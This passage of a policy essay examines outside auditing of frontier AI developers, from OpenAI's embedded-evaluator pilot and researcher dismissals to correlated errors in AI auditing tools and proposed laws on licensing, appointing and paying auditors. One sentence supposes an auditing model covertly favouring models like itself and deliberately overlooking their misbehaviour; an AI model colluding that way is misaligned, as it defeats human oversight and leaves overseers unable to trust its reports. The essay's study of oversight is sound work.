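In response, OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

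OpenAI has opened training data, intermediate versions of models and monitoring records to people who couldn't see them before, though no law required it to. But it made a specific promise about access and has so far given less than it promised. Mowshowitz, who welcomes the programme and calls the four evaluators good choices, notes that OpenAI's announcement links the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. The agreements may well satisfy the accord.

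The loss of informal contact probably matters more than any single missing document. Evaluators with a list of agreed questions can find faults that somebody already suspects. Much of the reason for putting them inside a company, instead of sending them files, is that they can read Slack and might notice three engineers complaining about an odd result that nobody has connected with safety.

Apollo's position changed in the autumn. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, said that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. A day later, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the developer's decisions. In November, Apollo accepted a pilot with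 approved staff and agreed questions, and called it an ambitious first step.

Apollo may have been right to accept. Four months of limited access will teach it more than refusing would have, and it can press for better terms next time. But its decision shows how weak an evaluator's bargaining position is. OpenAI could choose among several evaluators, or use none and face some criticism. An evaluator that studies the most capable models has only a few companies to deal with, and any of them can refuse it access.

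### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The reason is still disputed.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned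 that colleagues who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI gives a different account. It said an internal investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it agreed with the letter about keeping models easy to monitor. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, while OpenAI maintained that the misconduct went further.

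OpenAI has not made its evidence public, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that none of the three responded to interview requests. An outsider can't tell from these statements whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't disclose without exposing the same secrets again, or the three may be right that it used a vague rule to remove critics. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far it has not, and six weeks later METR was one of its four assessors.

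The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. An employee who reads this and doesn't know what Korbak did wrong will probably say less to the next evaluator, even about things the evaluator is entitled to hear. OpenAI could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell embedded assessors without asking first, and by letting someone outside management review any dismissal that involves contact with an assessor. The approved lists partly do the first, since an employee on a list knows that conversations are permitted, but they also put everyone else off limits.

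### Refusing payment

METR refuses developers' money, as Transluce did for the OpenAI pilot, and this removes the fee from V in the formula. But an evaluator that studies frontier models also needs developers to grant it access again. If METR lost access to a developer, it would lose the chance to do the work its donors fund, along with some of the free model use it receives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

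A developer can influence an evaluator more through access than through money. An evaluator that loses a $500,000 fee can look for another client or a donor, but only OpenAI can let it examine OpenAI's training runs. Without ending access, the developer can offer fewer days next time, a narrower question or slower answers, each with a plausible explanation. The people who investigated the Hugging Face breach had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI may have been busy with the aftermath, but the example shows how much a company's schedule can limit an investigation.

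Paying evaluators regardless of the result has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes its earlier work with outside testers. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates them with money or subsidised computing, whether or not their findings are positive. These terms rule out payment for a favourable report, but testers still want to be invited to the next launch, and OpenAI decides whom to invite. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this concern with CNBC, asking whether an auditor would stop getting business after an unfavourable report.

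So far, METR has published findings that the companies it examined probably didn't like. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. OpenAI invited METR back even after METR helped write the report on the Hugging Face breach.

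This is evidence that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still criticize it. But METR is unusually well protected, because it has ample funding from donors and a developer that dropped it after a harsh report would draw press coverage. A less famous evaluator could lose its access without anyone noticing. The public record is also biased, because only evaluators who got access can publish what they found. It leaves out those whom developers never invited and those who asked for stronger terms and walked away.

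A developer could voluntarily give up some of this power, for example by promising an evaluator three years of access that the developer could end only if an outside arbitrator confirmed a security breach. This would lower d in the formula for as long as the promise lasts. A six-week pilot with an intended follow-up has nearly the opposite effect, because OpenAI will decide on the terms of the second assessment at about the time Transluce is writing up the first.

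### When AI tools do the auditing

With independent funding and guaranteed access, auditors would still depend on AI. They increasingly use it to read AI companies' records, because there are far more than people can read. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach wrote that they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

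A second AI checker can catch some of these mistakes, but only if it doesn't make the same ones. Suppose each of two checkers misses a share m of faults. The share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m),

where r is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 10% and their errors are independent (r = 0), both miss only 1% of faults. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss 5.5%. Among 1,000 faults, that means 55 undetected instead of 10. Put another way, when the first checker misses a fault, the second now misses it 55% of the time instead of 10%.

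A weaker checker can therefore be more useful than a better one that tends to miss the same faults as the first AI. A human who misses 20% of faults, independently of the AI, would reduce the undetected share to 2%, compared with 5.5% for a second AI that misses only 10%. But people are slow and expensive, so the human can check only a sample.

AI models probably make correlated errors, because they learn from much of the same text and developers often train them in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to have more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.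 These results suggest that buying a second model from another supplier won't make the two checkers independent. The 60% isn't the r in the formula, though, because it counts only the questions that both models got wrong.

The problem is worse if the auditor uses the developer's own model to audit that developer's systems. The same weakness in the model's training could cause both the bad behaviour and the failure to notice it. A model that covertly favoured models like itself might also overlook the behaviour deliberately. Auditors with free use of a developer's models may be tempted to rely on them anyway, because they may be the cheapest tool for the audit.

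Auditors can estimate how often two checkers miss the same faults by planting known faults in the records and counting how many each checker misses and how many both miss. If each misses about 100 of 1,000 planted faults and both miss about 55, the correlation between their misses is roughly 0.5. The test can cover only the kinds of fault that people have already thought of. If the auditors, the developer's staff and the AI tools all overlook the same kind of misbehaviour, nobody will think to plant it, and the measured error rate will be lower than the real one.

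## Proposals to change who licenses, appoints and pays auditors

Auditing can fail to serve safety because companies buy too few audits, the audits test the wrong things, or the auditor depends on the company it examines. Most reform proposals address only one or two of these problems. Some have begun to become law, and California enacted one in a much weaker form than an earlier draft.

### Private verifiers with a government licence

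In 2023 Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". The government would require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators that it licenses. It would tell these regulators what to achieve, such as keeping accidents below a certain rate, and let them compete to find the best way to do it.

Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI policy, put forward a similar scheme in June 2025. It calls the private examiners independent verification organisations (IVOs). Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, criticises the scheme but describes it clearly. It works roughly like this:

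1. The government sets the safety outcomes it wants, but not the test methods.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence to check whether developers meet them.
3. A developer that opts in hires one of the licensed IVOs.
4. The IVO examines the developer and grants or refuses a certificate.
5. A certified developer gets partial protection from some kinds of lawsuit.
6. If an IVO fails to ensure the outcomes, the government can take away its licence.

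Hadfield and Clark would also let a private regulator penalise a developer. Scholl points out that Fathom's IVOs have no such power. They can only drop the developer, which means losing a paying client.

The scheme is meant to address both weak demand and the choice of the wrong tests. Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to buy, and the government can choose outcomes that matter to people who are not customers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports a federal bill built on the same idea, argues that licensing verifiers is more flexible than writing technical standards into law, because models and good practice keep changing.

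The last step is hardest for catastrophic risks. A government can count how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice and compare the clients of one IVO with those of another, but it can't do this for engineered epidemics. It could learn very little about which IVOs had done their job from ten years without an engineered epidemic, just as an insurer learns very little about rare losses from a few years without claims.

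### Whether verifiers would compete by being lenient

Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks competition would ruin the scheme. An IVO that demanded more than the government's minimum would slow its clients down and cost them money, so they would switch to a faster, cheaper one. He compares IVOs to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which also had government approval. Refusing to take part would have lost the agencies business at once, while the penalties for their generous ratings came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. Accountants are not a much better precedent, because those who audited FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

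Customers may not correct this. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire code because they could lose the building, but buyers of AI would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Scholl therefore expects some of them to like a developer with an undemanding IVO, because the developer would seem to focus on useful features.

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, agrees that the danger exists but thinks government oversight removes it. He told CNBC that without oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". An IVO that did this could lose its licence under Fathom's scheme.

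How well this reply works depends on what causes an IVO to lose its licence. Suppose the licence is worth $50 million, and leniency raises the IVO's chance of keeping a $4 million client by 50 percentage points, an expected gain of $2 million. If the government revokes the licence only after a disaster, and leniency adds half a percentage point to the chance of one, the expected loss is $250,000, so the IVO has good reason to be lenient. If officials recheck its work and have a 20% chance of catching the leniency, the expected loss is $10 million. In this example, the IVO has a financial reason to stay honest once the chance of being caught exceeds 4%.

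Freedman is therefore right only if the government regularly rechecks the work, can recognise a poor assessment before anybody gets hurt, and is willing to revoke a licence. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately spared large accounting firms because so few were left. If only three IVOs can examine a frontier developer, officials would have the same reason to spare them.

### California's voluntary system

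In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill on independent verification organizations (IVOs), but the final law omits much of Fathom's scheme.

SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. Those that do can choose which one and pay it "at reasonable market rates", provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

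The final law dropped the protection from lawsuits. An earlier version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

This avoids rewarding a developer for having a certificate regardless of how the developer behaves, but it also removes the main reason to buy one. In the earlier example of a suspected fault, a $30,000 audit was well worth buying because it gave full protection. If the audit only lowers the victims' chance of winning from 30% to 25%, it saves the company $20,000 on average, which is less than its price. A developer might still hire an IVO to reassure customers or because it expects stricter rules.

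The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit needed for compliance with California law must join a state register first. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors can't review systems they helped to build, and must describe any important gaps in their access. They must also keep the evidence behind their conclusions for ten years. Under the law, reasonable pay from the company under audit is not in itself a conflict of interest. Accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

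An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for twelve months after finishing the audit. The final law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

AB 1405 is meant to address auditors who are incompetent or not independent, but it doesn't create demand for audits, because California doesn't require frontier developers to have one. Neither law requires anyone to publish an audit's findings. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on two open questions. According to Jefferson Public Radio, these were whether to require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether to define an adequate audit.

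### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

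This deals with weak demand and partly with access, since a developer can no longer refuse to show an auditor its records. It does less about the auditor's dependence on the developer, because an Illinois auditor will have a legal right to the documents but no right to be rehired the next year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

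The audit may also test the wrong things. Every developer must write a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own plan, and whether its internal controls work. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the thresholds are sensible, so a developer with modest safety aims can pass, as it can under ISO/IEC 42001.

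*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that a developer that fails to have the audit done can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A missing audit is easy to notice because the developer has to publish the report. By the estimates of Brundage and colleagues, the first fine is large enough to justify an AAL-1 audit but hardly a deeper one, and the law does not specify a level of assurance. However, it requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which should rule out the least thorough audits.

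No public body in Illinois licenses or disciplines these auditors. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* criticises the law for requiring "demonstrated competence" without setting up a licence, register or board. The attorney general could fine a developer for hiring an obviously unqualified auditor, but under the law the state receives a redacted copy of the audit report, which makes a weak audit harder to spot.

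*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before 2028. This would help a developer find and fix faults early, but it could also show the developer which auditors are easy to satisfy.

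### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would go further than any of the state laws. It would separate two jobs that people often call auditing.

Large developers would hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety plans, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the plans and safeguards were good enough. This second requirement would apply to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The IVO would also examine risks from models that the developer uses only internally. Few commercial customers pay anyone to examine those risks.

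The bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) gives examiners access to staff and systems as well as documents. The IVO decides how often to report and must describe any important limits on its access. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year, so paying the fine instead of complying would be much more expensive than in Illinois.

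Under the bill, an IVO that concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model, initially for up to 45 days. Fathom (2026), which helped to draft the bill, would like the government to have milder powers that it could use earlier, so that companies close gaps before a catastrophe is near. This seems sensible, because an IVO that can report only emergencies may hesitate for a long time before declaring one.

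#### What counts as good enough

Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model passes when the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. Two honest IVOs might estimate that chance at 1% and 10% and so reach opposite conclusions, and the developer can hire the one with the lower estimate.

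The bill lets each developer choose its IVO, so it addresses independence less well than it addresses demand and the choice of tests. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs had become too close to the industry. Fathom says the government could revoke the licence of an IVO whose work proves unreliable. As in Fathom's original scheme, the effect of that threat would depend on how closely officials check IVOs' work. The sponsors' summary lists no protection from lawsuits for developers that pass verification.

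#### Prospects

The bill would stop states, including Illinois, from imposing their own audit duties for catastrophic AI risk. In September it was waiting in a House committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined AI bill in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, though Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) think it is not yet clear what they will do about AI. IVOs have some support in both parties, and OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports the bill's IVO provisions.

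### The EU code of practice

Developers can sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies.

Signatories to the code agree to have independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The Illinois law does not require tests of the model. A developer can skip the outside tests if it shows that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched properly for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer may be able to qualify for it more easily by offering evaluators little time or poor terms. The table compares the main measures.

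| | California | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a frontier developer use an outside examiner? | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Yes | Yes if it signs, with exceptions |
| Who chooses the examiner? | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs in the top tier | The developer |
| What does the examiner judge? | Whatever the two agree | Compliance with the law and the developer's own plan | Compliance and, in the top tier, whether the safeguards are adequate | The model's systemic risks |

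Under all four, the developer chooses its examiner. Legislators have done a lot to address weak demand and some work to address the wrong tests, but they have barely changed the arrangement in which audited companies pay their auditors.

### Paying auditors from a common fund

With a common fund, an auditor's next contract would not depend on money from the developer it audits. Under a plan published by Tech Policy Press in 2025, each frontier developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would choose and pay the auditors. By the plan's estimate, each company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Even the lower amount would cover an audit at the highest assurance levels, once auditors are able to carry one out.

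A fund could also pay for tests that no single company has reason to develop. In the earlier example, none of five developers would pay for a $10 million test alone. A fund that took $2 million from each to pay for it would leave every developer $1 million better off.

But a developer that stays out of a voluntary fund would still benefit from the new test, and one that dislikes a report could stop contributing. The fund therefore works better if the law makes payment compulsory. It also needs a right of access to developers' systems. Companies could also influence the fund through its board. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would give civil society a say in running the fund and set up a protected channel for assessors to report interference.

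Like Anthropic, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, favours pooled funding. She wants companies and governments to contribute. Government money would remove the developers' influence over the budget. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a draft bill of June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for the federal centre that evaluates AI systems and develops voluntary standards. That is more than METR's donors promised over six months, but Congress would have to approve the money and could later cut it. Officials who want faster AI development might also prefer not to pay for unwelcome findings. Scholl makes the related point that a good safety record has not kept vaccines out of politics.

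### Assigning auditors

A public body could assign auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, or choose them itself, even if the developer still paid. Assignment costs little, but it requires a pool of examiners who can all do the work. If only two organisations can examine a frontier developer's training runs, choosing between them at random makes it harder for the developer to shop around, but both will still want to keep its goodwill.

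Developers could fairly object to revealing their most valuable secrets to auditors they did not pick, and might ask for a veto on security grounds. The body that assigns auditors could allow one refusal, with written reasons. Unlimited refusals would let developers choose their own auditors again.

Scholl raises a different problem, which is that Fathom's scheme relies on competition to improve testing methods, and an IVO that gets its clients by lottery has no reason to improve. This is true of a simple lottery, but a public body could weight the draw by accuracy. If rechecks showed that one IVO found 80% of planted faults and another 50%, the first could get most of the assignments. IVOs would then compete on accuracy instead of on pleasing developers, at least for the kinds of fault that people know how to plant.

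A milder proposal, published in Tech Policy Press, would replace assessors who work with a single company after a set period, as Britain does for the auditors of listed companies. Audits of clothing factories suggest that auditors who already know a factory may report fewer problems, but a new team needs time to learn a developer's systems. If that takes two months, it would take up about 6% of the auditors' time with rotation every three years and about 17% with rotation every year.

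### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects firms that audit listed companies and can fine them or bar them from the work. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for it, and its budget for 2025 was close to $400 million.

An AI equivalent could be far smaller, because there are few frontier developers. If ten of them each had a $1 million audit every year, repeating two audits in full would cost about $2 million, plus permanent staff. Each auditor would know that its work had a one-in-five chance of being repeated. This would help counter the effects of auditors' dependence on developers, even if developers still chose and paid them.

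California's register is a start, but the agency investigates auditors mainly after someone reports misconduct. New York City enforced its law on hiring tools in a similar way and found very little. A developer that got a lenient audit won't complain, and outsiders may never see the report. The duty to keep evidence for ten years would help an inspector more, since the model may no longer be available when someone rechecks the audit.

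An inspection body can't do much about a test that measures the wrong thing. While experts are scarce, it would also have to hire people who could otherwise be doing audits.

### Audit conditions in public purchasing

A government can also create demand as a customer, often without a new law. It could refuse to buy from a frontier developer that has not had an AAL-2 audit, and require the developer to show the report to the agency making the purchase. If a contract would bring the developer $20 million in profit and the audit costs $1 million, the developer will probably agree. A town whose contract is worth $50,000 doesn't have this leverage unless it buys jointly with others.

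American governments already attach conditions to AI contracts. *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft federal clause on data ownership, licensing and the use of "American AI systems". The FRONTIER Act would leave state purchasing rules in place, so Illinois could still require audits from its suppliers if Congress overrode the state's audit law.

Like other buyers, an agency will tend to ask only about the product it uses, unless the condition covers the developer as a whole. The agency would also need staff who can tell a good audit from a poor one, and would probably pay for the audit through a higher contract price. A developer can also turn down a contract if it thinks the audit would expose too much.

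### Minimum compliance and the right to stop

Several of these designs rely on a legal duty, so they face Matt O'Shaughnessy's objection that companies will do only the minimum required. He adds that such a duty can make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need to change a company more deeply. An engineer who believes that an audit is done only to comply with Illinois law may answer the auditor's questions without volunteering anything else.

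This is a real drawback, but companies can end a voluntary audit once it stops being useful to them. In the earlier example, by the fourth year after a public breach, the developer had no financial reason to keep its outside evaluators. A compulsory audit would continue. It might be less thorough than the best voluntary audit, but it would also cover developers that would never have invited an evaluator.

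A legal minimum could do harm if companies used it as an excuse to drop deeper work. OpenAI might decide that one Illinois audit a year is enough and not renew its agreements with outside evaluators. Legislators could reduce this risk by raising the minimum as auditors learn to do more, and by having inspectors recheck the audits, since a company can't rely on the cheapest report if an inspector may reject it. They could also make developers give public reasons when they end an outside assessment early or replace an auditor. This would cost almost nothing, and the public would learn when a company had dropped an examiner it found too strict.
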